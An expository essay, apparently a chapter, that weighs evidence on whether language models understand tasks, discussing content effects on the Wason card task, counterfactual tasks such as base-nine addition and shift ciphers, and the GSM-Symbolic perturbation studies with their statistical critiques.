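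People do far better when the same logic comes in a familiar setting. Suppose the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". Many more people see that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Psychologists call such differences content effects because only the subject matter changes.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave people and language models the same problems, written for the study so that the models couldn't have memorised them. Twelve card problems had realistic rules, such as that clients who go skydiving must have a parachute. Twelve had arbitrary ones, such as that cards with a plural word must have a positive emotion. Everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six. The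 team first recruited 625 people online. When those people did badly, the team recruited another 360 and offered them a bonus of 50 pence for a correct answer. The bonus made no significant difference.

The table gives approximate accuracy on a rule of typical difficulty, calculated from the regression results in the preprint *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022). The slower participants are those who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem.

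| | Arbitrary rule | Realistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Faster participants | 8% | 12% |
| Slower participants | 16% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 11% | 73% |
| Random choice | 17% | 17% |

Most people did worse than chance because they tended to pick the two cards the rule mentions. The larger models generally did better than the people. All five models in the main experiment did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, though for two of them the difference was only marginally significant.

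The team also asked whether short arguments were valid, such as "All students read. Some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors." People readily see that this is invalid, but often accept an argument of the same form that concludes that some students write essays. The models had the same bias. PaLM 2-M, a mid-sized Google model, was right 85 percent of the time when logic and common belief agreed, but only 27 percent when they conflicted, which is much worse than chance.

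If the first premise is true, these results show that most people don't understand "if". A sceptic could accept that, and say that people have only a patchy grasp of conditional reasoning and manage in familiar settings by other means. The sceptic would have to include mathematicians, since even they scored below 50 percent on the arbitrary version in an earlier study. But most of us would rather say that people understand "if" and sometimes fail to apply what they understand. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that abstract reasoning, in both people and models, may be a matter of degree and sensitive to content. If so, we have to weaken the first premise to say that whoever understands a task copes with *most* such changes, or copes better than someone who doesn't.

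The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for holding machines to a standard that people don't meet. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics have examined the performance of machines much more sceptically than the human performance they compare it with. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the same worry about grammar, where researchers excuse people's slips but may expect near-perfect scores from a network. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People readily answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes that they don't understand the question. Early or small language models often made the same mistake.

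This objection works only where people also fail. It doesn't help with the altered riddles of Fascendini and colleagues, on which people improved and models got worse. Even when people and models share a weakness, the causes may differ. Lampinen and colleagues consider two explanations of the content effects in models. The models may have copied human mistakes from their training text, or they may have developed the same habit for the same reason people did, because expecting believable things is usually a good way to be right. If the models only copied the mistakes, the resemblance to people is weak evidence of a shared kind of understanding.

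### Must understanding work as ours does?

The first premise also relies on people judging which changes leave a task's principle intact, and they judge by what seems trivial to them. Counting the r's in "strawberry" seems to people a very easy test of whether a system knows its letters, but a language model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters inside them. Grzankowski and colleagues compare a miscount to a failure of perception, which is weak evidence about the model's ability to count or reason.

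Millière and Rathkopf use the term "anthropocentric bias" for judging models by human standards without good reason. One form of it is to treat every failure as a lack of ability, ignoring obstacles like those above. Another, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a model's results, even when they are as good as people's, because the model reached them in an unhuman way. They imagine a model that has learned a general procedure for addition, different from the one taught in schools. It would be odd to deny that this model can add, though one might deny it of a model that only looked sums up in a table. In their view, whether a model has the ability depends on how general and flexible its procedure is.

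One might object that we can only measure language models against human thought, because it is the only undisputed example of thought we have and the models learned from human text. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they deny that a system must resemble us to have an ability.

I think they are right about this, but it only removes a bad reason for saying that a model doesn't understand, without showing that it does. A general procedure should also produce good answers across a wide range of cases, however it works internally, so a model that does well only on familiar items can't be defended by saying that it understands differently from us.

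### From one model to all of them

Readers often take a study of particular models to be about language models in general, which is risky because models can score very differently on the same test. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on a new set of 160 problems based on the card task. Half had rules about what someone must or must not do, such as that a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled, and half had arbitrary descriptive rules. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the right cards. With no examples in the prompt, Google's small Gemma 3 4B got 17.5 percent of the first kind right and 12.5 percent of the second. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, got 100 percent and 70 percent.

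So one could use the same test to argue either that language models can't reason about rules or that they do it far better than people. Fewer than 10 percent of people solve the standard abstract version. The content effect has persisted more than the low scores have. All nine models did better on rules about conduct, and *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found a significant bias towards believable conclusions in most of the 14 models it tested.

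A model's stage of training also affects what its errors show. Three of the five models in Lampinen's main experiment were base models, which have only been pretrained. *Position* (2025) argues that a base model's output may not be an attempt at a correct answer, because the model is continuing text and plenty of text contains mistakes. If so, its errors are weak evidence about models trained to follow instructions. The worry is small in this case because Lampinen and colleagues found much the same content effects in the two instruction-trained models.

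A sceptic can reply that some weaknesses come from the design that all these models share. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) classes such weaknesses as "fundamental" failures, which are usually built into the architecture and appear across many kinds of task. A failure of this kind would justify a general conclusion, but a low score from one model can't show that the architecture is the cause. One would have to find the same failure in many models, see it persist as they improve, and ideally explain how the architecture produces it.

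### The sceptic's replies

If a model's defenders can blame every failure on the format, the instructions or the tokens, the claim that the model understands becomes impossible to test.

Each excuse can be tested. If the format caused the failure, then changing the format should remove it. Firestone describes a case in which such a prediction failed. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may just be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Because he failed even when he didn't have to speak, it became much more reasonable to say that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language.

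The card experiments provide evidence on both sides. Five solved examples should make a task clear. When Lampinen and colleagues gave them to Chinchilla, a base model from Google DeepMind, it improved noticeably on realistic rules but little or not at all on arbitrary ones, so confusion about the task can't be the main reason it failed on those. But when the team prompted a stronger model to write out a chain of thought, it became fairly accurate on arbitrary and nonsense rules as well. The scoring method also mattered. The main method corrected for how likely each answer was without the question. With uncorrected probabilities, PaLM 2-L, the larger version of PaLM 2-M, scored above 75 percent on every kind of rule.

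Even when a prompt turns a failure into a success, the result can be ambiguous. The chain-of-thought prompts helped most when their examples demonstrated exactly the reasoning that the problem needed. They may have brought out an ability the model already had, or they may have supplied a method that the model only had to follow. Some evidence from inside the networks supports the first explanation. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues, who found that models learn ways of reasoning that don't depend on content, but that these are entangled with the models' knowledge of the world.

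The sceptic's other reply is that the distinction between competence and performance applies to successes as well as failures. A system can succeed at a task it doesn't understand, like a student who cheats, just as it can fail at one it does. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes much the same point as Block did with his lookup table, that good output alone never establishes an ability. Millière and Rathkopf accept this, but they complain that researchers apply the distinction to models' successes and almost never to their failures. A defender who explains away every failure and takes every success at face value makes the reverse mistake of applying it only to failures.

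### How much one result should count

A little arithmetic shows how much difference these objections make. By Bayes' rule, a failed test changes the odds against understanding like this:

odds after = odds before × P(fail | does not understand) / P(fail | understands)

Suppose a system that understands the task would fail a certain test 30 percent of the time, and one that doesn't would fail it 90 percent of the time. (The percentages in this paragraph and the next are invented.) A failure then multiplies the odds against understanding by 90/30, or 3. Someone who began at even odds should now think there is a 25 percent chance that the system understands. But if the test's format is so awkward that even a system that understands would fail 60 percent of the time, the factor is 90/60, or 1.5, and the chance falls only to 40 percent.

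A pass can be weighed as evidence in the same way as a failure. If a system that understands passes 70 percent of the time and one that doesn't passes 10 percent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds in favour of understanding by 7. Someone who started at even odds should then be about 88 percent confident that the system understands. If contamination lets a system without understanding pass half the time, the factor drops to 70/50, or 1.4, and the same person should be only 58 percent confident. In this example contamination removes most of a pass's value as evidence, as bad formatting did for a failure.

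The human results on the card task can replace one of the invented numbers. Suppose the slower participants understood what "if" means. They still failed about 84 percent of the time on arbitrary rules, and someone choosing two cards at random would fail 83 percent of the time. The factor is almost 1, so one wrong answer on this version of the task is almost no evidence of a lack of understanding. This assumes that a model that understands would fail about as often as a person, the sort of assumption Millière and Rathkopf warn about. A wrong answer would be much stronger evidence on a test that nearly everyone who understands it passes.

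Repeating a test helps only if the results are independent. If each failure multiplies the odds against understanding by 1.5, five independent failures would multiply them by about 7.6. But if one awkward answer format caused all five, the last four add almost no evidence to the first, and running the test once in a different format would be more useful.

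## Familiar tasks with a changed rule: base-nine sums, ciphers and scrambled alphabets

One way to vary a familiar task without requiring much new skill is to change one rule and keep the method. Someone who understands carrying should be able to carry at nine instead of ten, and someone who can decode a message by moving each letter back three places should be able to move it back two. In 2023 several groups of researchers found that the best models of the time often failed at such tasks. Newer models have overcome some of these weaknesses.

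### Carrying at nine

In base nine, 27 + 62 = 100. The digits run from 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the one to its right. So 27 means two nines and seven, which is 25 in ordinary numbers, and 62 means six nines and two, which is 56. Their sum is 81, or nine nines, which is written as 100 in base nine. The column method from school gives the same result. 7 + 2 makes nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1, and then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so one writes another 0 and carries another 1. Someone who adds in base ten out of habit gets 89, which isn't a valid base-nine number because it contains the digit 9.

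Wu and colleagues gave 1,000 two-digit sums in each of several bases to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and to three other models. When GPT-4 answered directly, it got every base-ten sum right but only 23 percent of the base-nine sums. When prompted to think step by step, it got 98 percent of the base-ten sums and 39 percent of the base-nine sums right. It could usually give the next number in base nine, so it mostly interpreted the instruction to use that base correctly.

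The team changed the rules of ten other tasks in the same way. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on six of the eleven when it was prompted to think step by step. The last column gives its score on the comprehension check, an easier question about the changed rule.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual version | Changed version | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base nine | 98% | 39% | 90% |
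| Working out what a Python program returns | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Placing objects on a map from compass directions | All directions turned by 180 degrees | 98% | 9% | 100% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops start in each other's places | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | Exactly two of the three cards must share a number | 100% | 61% | 96% |
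| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |

The chess result is worse than it looks, because half the openings were legal and guessing would have scored 50 percent. GPT-4 could give the new positions of the knights and bishops, but it could hardly use them to judge whether a move was legal. The drop in the logic task was the smallest of the six, and it resembles the content effects that psychologists find in people.

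GPT-4's accuracy in a base seems to have depended on how often that base appeared in its training text, which shouldn't matter if GPT-4 had one general method of addition. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, while hardly anyone uses 9 or 11. Answering directly, GPT-4 scored 82 percent in base 8 and 63 percent in base 16, but 23 percent in base 9 and 38 percent in base 11. These scores also help answer the objection that base 9 is simply harder than base 10. If bases got harder the further they were from 10, bases 9 and 11 should have been the easiest of the four.

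But GPT-4 was doing more than reciting. When the prompt included 16 worked examples, its base-nine score rose from 39 to 88 percent. Sixteen examples can't contain the answers to a thousand sums, so GPT-4 must have been following some procedure, whether it already had one or picked it up from the examples. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in a model. They also found that models that did better on the usual version of a task mostly did better on the changed version too. In one exception, with the compass turned by 180 degrees, Google's PaLM 2 got 91 percent of the maps right and GPT-4 got 9 percent, although GPT-4 was better with ordinary directions.

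Wu and colleagues suggest that people could manage the changed tasks given enough time. That is plausible, but they didn't test people, who would also make mistakes in base nine. The scores are also old. Today's models solve far harder mathematics, and it would be surprising if they still failed at two-digit sums in base nine. They might still fail, though, because the test was designed to show that success on harder but familiar problems doesn't guarantee success on easier, unfamiliar ones.

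### Why some ciphers are harder than others

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!", and moving each letter back 13 places decodes it. The same method works for all 25 possible shifts.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a hundred ordinary sentences in each of the 25 shift ciphers, told it the shift and showed it an example. It decoded 82 percent of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76 percent with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13, but fewer than 3 percent with any other shift, including only 2 percent with a shift of 2. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common on the web. People use a shift of 1 to explain what a cipher is, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers.

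McCoy and colleagues had predicted this from the way language models learn. A model spends most of its training predicting internet text, so they expected that training to affect how it performs other tasks. Most simply, they expected a model to do better at tasks that appear often in its training text, because it has had more practice at them.

They also predicted that a model should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text. Their argument uses Bayes' rule. For a given input, the most probable output is the one that maximises

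P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well an output fits the input, and the second how common the output is in general. In a cipher only one output fits, so the second factor shouldn't matter. But a model's estimate of the fit is imperfect, so several outputs remain possible and the more common ones have an advantage. In one test sentence GPT-4 changed the odd name "Annathon" to "Annabeth". To use invented figures, suppose the model's estimate of the fit was ten times higher for "Annathon", but "Annabeth" was fifty times more common in text. Multiplying the two factors would then favour "Annabeth" by five to one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave somewhat as if it carried out this calculation.

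The results fit this prediction too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of ordinary sentences but only 13 percent of jumbled ones such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Its wrong answers were often fluent sentences. With a shift of 12, for example, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the right answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning."

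GPT-4 put 80 percent of word lists into alphabetical order correctly, but only 32 percent into reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. The difficulty of going backwards doesn't seem to explain the gap, because GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending order (82 percent) and descending order (80 percent), which web text mentions about equally often.

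Tokenization doesn't explain the failures either, since GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9 percent of a thousand words it receives as single tokens. So the cipher results are fairly strong evidence that GPT-4 did not grasp what a shift is, at least when it had to answer without much working. We would say the same of a person who could decode shifts of 1 and 3 but not 2. McCoy and colleagues, who used simple prompts, claim only that rare tasks are harder for language models than common ones, not that the models can't do them.

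In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of their earlier study to check whether extra working would help. They used a preview version of OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, whose chain of thought was hidden from users. On the original lists, most of the gap between common and rare tasks disappeared. For example, GPT-4 had formed 76 percent of acronyms correctly from the first letters of words but only 3 percent from the second letters, while o1 scored 100 percent and 99.9 percent.

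The gap came back when the team made the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was again clearly better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. With less likely sentences, it was better at ciphers with a shift of 13 than at those with a shift of 12. Its accuracy on ciphers also still depended on how likely the answer was, ranging from 92 percent for the most likely sentences to 47 percent for the least likely. Even where it did equally well on both versions of a task, it sometimes wrote far more hidden text for the rare one.

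The extra text is weak evidence against understanding. Most people take longer to say the alphabet backwards than forwards, though they understand what "backwards" means. The drop to 47 percent is stronger evidence, because the method of decoding doesn't depend on whether the message makes sense. But o1-preview dates from September 2024, and its scores don't show how much of this weakness remains in models two years newer.

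### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people say i j k m. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced puzzles like this to study how people make analogies. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave a set of these puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates. Without seeing worked examples, GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of problem. The psychologists concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model.

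GPT-3 might have relied on its familiarity with the alphabet. Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested this in *Response* (2023) by giving GPT-3 and people a made-up alphabet with each problem.

The alphabet begins with x y l k w b f z t n, continues with j r q a h v g m and ends with u o p d i c s e. If b f z t changes to b f z n, what should p d i c change to? In the example, the first three letters stay the same and t changes to n, the next letter in this alphabet. The letter after c is s, so the answer is p d i s. Someone who slips back into the ordinary alphabet will answer p d i d.

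Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a more systematic version with 263 online participants and three OpenAI models. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the whole alphabet with a row of symbols. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got much worse, especially with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75 percent of these problems right, GPT-3 got 49 percent and GPT-4 got 45 percent. People had a clear advantage only on these simplest problems. When the problems also required a further step, such as carrying a pattern over from letters to numbers, people got 36 percent right and GPT-3 got 33 percent.

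Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the models were failing at counting rather than analogy. Solving a problem in a scrambled alphabet, they argued, requires converting letters into positions. In the example above, b f z t is 6, 7, 8, 9 and changes to 6, 7, 8, 10, so p d i c, which is 21, 22, 23, 24, should change to 21, 22, 23, 25. That takes accurate counting, which language models are known to be bad at, so they tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it usually wrote code to look up the positions of the letters, and then it did about as well as people. GPT-4 without code did much worse. A second, new alphabet gave nearly the same results, so GPT-4 had not simply memorised the answers to Hodel and West's problems.

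They also found that many of the wrong answers were reasonable. In one problem, x k l y w changes to x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the new alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters explains the change equally well. The two rules give different answers for h r q a j. Of the 50 errors that GPT-4 made with code, 23 (46 percent) followed a valid alternative rule like this one, close to the 39 percent that Lewis and Mitchell had reported for people.

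Lewis and Mitchell deny that these problems require counting. To solve the example, a solver only has to find c in the list and read the next letter, without knowing that c is the 24th. They had also asked GPT-4 directly for the next letter, and it answered correctly every time, even for letters that had moved. It named the previous letter correctly almost every time. So on the simplest problems, GPT-4 had the information it needed but often failed to use it. Trouble with counting better explains errors on Webb and colleagues' harder problems, in which a letter moves two places.

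Their experiment also changed more than one thing at once. GPT-4 without code was told to give only the answer, while GPT-4 with code was free to explain its reasoning and usually did so at length. Some of the improvement may have come from the chain of thought rather than the counting. Either way, the result shows that GPT-4 could do better than it did under simple prompts, and that the gap between GPT-4 and people on this set of problems closed in 2024.

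Another of Lewis and Mitchell's tests is harder to explain by counting. They used number puzzles in a three-by-three grid, such as one with the rows 2 2 2, 5 5 5 and 6 6 and a blank. On the original puzzles, where the blank is always at the bottom right, GPT-4 got 81 percent right and people got 72 percent. When Lewis and Mitchell put the blank somewhere else, people got 77 percent right and GPT-4 only 48 percent, although in a separate check it had always been able to say where the blank was. Moving the blank leaves the pattern unchanged and adds nothing to count. But the model now has to go back and fill in the blank instead of just continuing the text, a demand that people hardly notice, so the drop may be partly a problem of format.

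Researchers still use scrambled alphabets. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026) tests models from several companies on one fixed reordering of the alphabet, because most earlier studies had used only OpenAI's models. It is more cautious than the original dispute, since it does not assume that success on these puzzles would establish a general ability to reason by analogy.

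### New problems and invented facts

A tester can also write new problems of a familiar kind instead of changing the rule of an old one. *Beyond Memorization* (Shelat, Raval and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard exercise from computer science courses, designing a finite automaton. This is an imaginary machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one letter at a time. Each letter sends it to some state, and it accepts the string if it ends in a state marked as accepting. For example, a machine with two states can accept exactly the strings with an even number of a's by switching states at every a.

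The team collected 90 published exercises, wrote 60 new ones by hand, and generated another 120 by building random machines and working out algebraically which strings each would accept. All three models they tested answered all 50 factual questions about automata correctly. The table gives the share of machines the models designed correctly when they had to answer directly.

| Model | Published exercises | New exercises |
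|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 84% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 85% | 29% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 90% | 59% |

Shelat and colleagues attribute the difference to memorisation, but the new exercises are often harder too. In their main example, all three models could design a machine that accepts strings whose third-last letter is a, but all failed when the a had to be fourth-last and "bb" was not allowed to come before any a. The smallest machine for the first task has eight states, because it has to track the last three letters, and the second task needs about twice as many. The team also rated 74 of the 180 new exercises as hard. Without new exercises that match the published ones in difficulty, or a group of students who attempted both, nobody can say how much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity.

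The low scores also depended on the prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made all three models slightly worse, but asking Gemini to try four different methods of construction raised its score on the new exercises from 29 to 54 percent. The team then gave the models hints about their mistakes, beginning with strings that their machines had wrongly accepted or rejected. This first hint corrected more than half of each model's failures on easy exercises, but on hard ones, between 39 and 54 percent of the failures remained even after the team told the models exactly what was wrong. A model that can't repair a machine after being shown the fault probably has trouble keeping track of how the machine's parts fit together, which is a more specific weakness than relying on memory.

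Other tests change facts about the world instead of the rules of a task. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tests six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on open-ended questions about what would follow if some premise were different. All were far from perfect, though they did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms determine more of the consequences. Since such questions have no single right answer, it is hard to say what score a person who understood them would get.

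In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions with definite answers about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every text by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones, adapting a method that other researchers had used on school mathematics problems. The replacements had to be consistent, so if the original had fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up. A model could answer from the text alone in both versions, but it could also draw on what it remembered when the text was the original.

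All nine models did worse on the fictitious texts, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points, when a question required reasoning and its answer had changed along with the facts. Over all the questions, the accuracy of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7 to 92.3 percent. That drop is far smaller than the gaps of 2023, but the model still made nearly twice as many mistakes. When the team raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, from low to medium, its accuracy improved on both kinds of text, but the gap between them remained.

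When the models got the reasoning questions wrong, it was rarely because they ignored the fictitious text and gave the real-world answer. Tighidet and colleagues found that only 1 to 3 percent of these wrong answers matched the original fact.

Memory may instead help the models when it agrees with the text. A model that misreads a passage about the real Apollo programme may still get the date right because it remembers it. If it misreads the fictitious version, it has no correct answer to remember, and its mistake won't look like a remembered fact. The results fit this explanation, since only three of the nine models did significantly worse with the fictitious text on reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same in both versions, where a remembered answer would still be correct. If this is right, some of the models' success on the original texts came from memory, and the scores on the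 fictitious texts better measure how well they reason from what they read.

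## Word problems and riddles with small changes

When a tester changes the rules of a task, a model may fail because the new version is harder. Several research groups have therefore kept the rules and changed only details, such as the names in a school mathematics problem or one word of a riddle. If a model solves the original but not the altered version, the difficulty of the task is a less likely explanation.

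### New names and numbers

GSM8K is a set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It is so popular that many models have probably seen some of its problems in training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Apple, tried to get round this by turning 100 of the problems into templates.

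In one problem, a toy collection contains 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62. How many balls were in the tube? (The answer is 14.) The template replaces the names and numbers with variables, gives each variable a range of values, and sets conditions that keep the answer sensible, such as requiring a division to leave no remainder. A program filled in every template 50 times, producing 5,000 new problems, or 50 new versions of the original 100-question test.

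The team also made some problems harder. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. The harder version cuts the price again, to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and takes 25 percent off bills above $10, so the hour costs $18.

The table shows the accuracy of five of the 25 models. Every model's prompt began with eight worked examples. The last column shows accuracy on problems with an extra clause that doesn't affect the answer.

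| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 87% | 79% | 42% | 22% |
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 85% | 81% | 38% | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 74% | 75% | 28% | 19% |

Most of the 25 models did somewhat worse with new names and numbers, and changing the numbers lowered their scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models could not really reason and were instead imitating solution steps from their training data. This explanation fits the strongest models poorly, since GPT-4o did as well on the new problems as on the originals, and o1-preview still did well with two added conditions.

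### How much of the drop is chance?

The original test has only 100 problems, so luck affects the score. If a model has a probability p of solving each problem, the standard error of its score on n problems, which measures how far luck typically moves it, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error for an accuracy of 95 percent on 100 problems is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. A model that can solve 95 percent of such problems will often score 93 or 97, and sometimes 91. The drop of about three points for o1-preview could easily be due to chance.

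Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov made this objection in their ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. They compared each model's scores on the old and new problems. Of the 25 models, 21 showed no significant difference, three did significantly worse on the new problems, and one did significantly better. Looking at several models together, they found weak evidence of a real decline.

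Mirzadeh and colleagues found statistically significant drops for most models because they treated the score on the original 100 problems as exact. They accept that the drops are not significant if one also allows for luck in that score, but they don't think extensive statistical testing adds much to their argument. Such testing does matter for this part of the argument, because the drops are often only a few points.

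They also thought it striking that a model's score varied across the 50 new versions of the test, but luck makes any score vary. Gemma 2 9B averaged 79 percent. If all the problems were equally hard for it, luck alone would give its scores a standard deviation of about 4 points, compared with the actual 3.

The new problems may also be slightly harder. In the toy template the total ranges from 100 to 500, so the program could never have produced the original total of 62. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that the larger numbers in this template would lower the score of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, by about 4.5 points through arithmetic errors. Its score actually fell by 5.9 points across all the templates.

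Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the new problems contain larger numbers overall. They retested 20 of the models, all small and with public weights, using a statistical method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Accuracy changed significantly for only eight models, and for four of those the change was no longer significant once they took the size of the numbers into account.

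The remaining drops had various causes. Phi-2, another small Microsoft model, no longer had a significant drop when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic. Google's Gemma 2B seemed to mix up which number belonged to which thing, since its drop disappeared when the worked examples began by listing all the quantities. Only two models had drops for which Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than reliance on learned patterns.

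A comparison with only 100 original problems can miss a real drop of several points, so contamination may well have raised some of the original scores. But the results with new names and numbers are weak evidence that language models in general can't reason.

### A clause that makes no difference

The drops in the last column of the table are much too large to be due to chance. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse when a problem contained an irrelevant clause. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since the smaller kiwis still count. Llama 3 8B and o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1-preview, both subtracted five and answered 185.

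Mirzadeh and colleagues took such mistakes as a sign that the models turn statements into calculations without understanding them. One could reply that the models made a reasonable guess about what the questioner wanted. People usually have a reason for mentioning the size of five kiwis, especially in a mathematics problem, where every number normally matters. A solver might suppose that the small ones don't count.

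This reply doesn't excuse every mistake. In another problem, Liam buys school supplies at stated current prices, and the question is how much he should pay now if prices were 10 percent lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10 percent off and answered $261.90. No sensible use of the clause about last year changes what Liam pays now, even though its presence suggests that the solver should use it. Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave two small models eight worked examples in which the right solution ignored an irrelevant clause. Neither model improved, although the examples should have helped if the models had merely misjudged what the questioner wanted.

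The LessWrong post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests the reply on newer models. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's leading model, wrote new clauses in the same style for 945 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant or whether a reasonable solver might use it, and classed only 117 as truly irrelevant. For example, it accepted a clause stating that some of the boys in the problem were siblings of some of the girls, but rejected one stating that three of a player's baskets had turned out to be worth two points instead of three.

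With all 945 clauses, accuracy fell about as much as in the Apple study. With only the 117 irrelevant ones, it fell by at most two points for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and none of these drops was statistically distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o was also in the Apple study, so its drop nearly vanished because of the choice of clauses, not because of progress since 2024.

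The choice of clauses is also the weak point of the rerun, because a language model made it. GPT-5.5 rejected a clause saying that an item had been on sale for €12 the month before, which most people would probably ignore when working out today's price. If clauses that mislead one model also mislead others, the filter would remove most of the mistakes even if the clauses behind them were clearly irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 36 percent of the clauses, compared with GPT-5.5's 12 percent, so the two judges often disagreed, though the drops remained indistinguishable from zero with either one. Having people solve the same 945 problems would show which clauses are really ambiguous.

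Recent models seem able to ignore a clearly irrelevant clause, at least when they can write out their working. They still tend to use a clause that might be relevant, and it is unclear how often a careful person would do the same.

### The same question in other words

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tested the effect of rewording on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. GPT-4o rewrote each question in entirely different words. It also wrote an indirect version, which described the main person or thing instead of naming it. Six models averaged 61.5 percent accuracy on the original questions, 56.4 percent on the reworded ones and 54.5 percent on the indirect ones.

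The results varied widely between models. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, from Meta and Alibaba, each lost almost 14 points on the reworded questions, while GPT-4o gained 9. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it wrote the new versions. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29 percent on the original questions, hardly better than guessing among four options, which suggests a fault in the test rather than in the model. The indirect questions also add a step, since the solver has to work out who or what the description refers to. With these problems and only 100 questions, the study is weak evidence that models depend on familiar wording.

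Długosz and colleagues found that results can also depend on the wording of the worked examples in the prompt. Eight of their models showed significant changes, but in five of them the changes disappeared when the team rewrote the examples, in any of four styles, without changing the problems. A result that depends on the style of the examples may have more to do with the prompt than with what a model understands.

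### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

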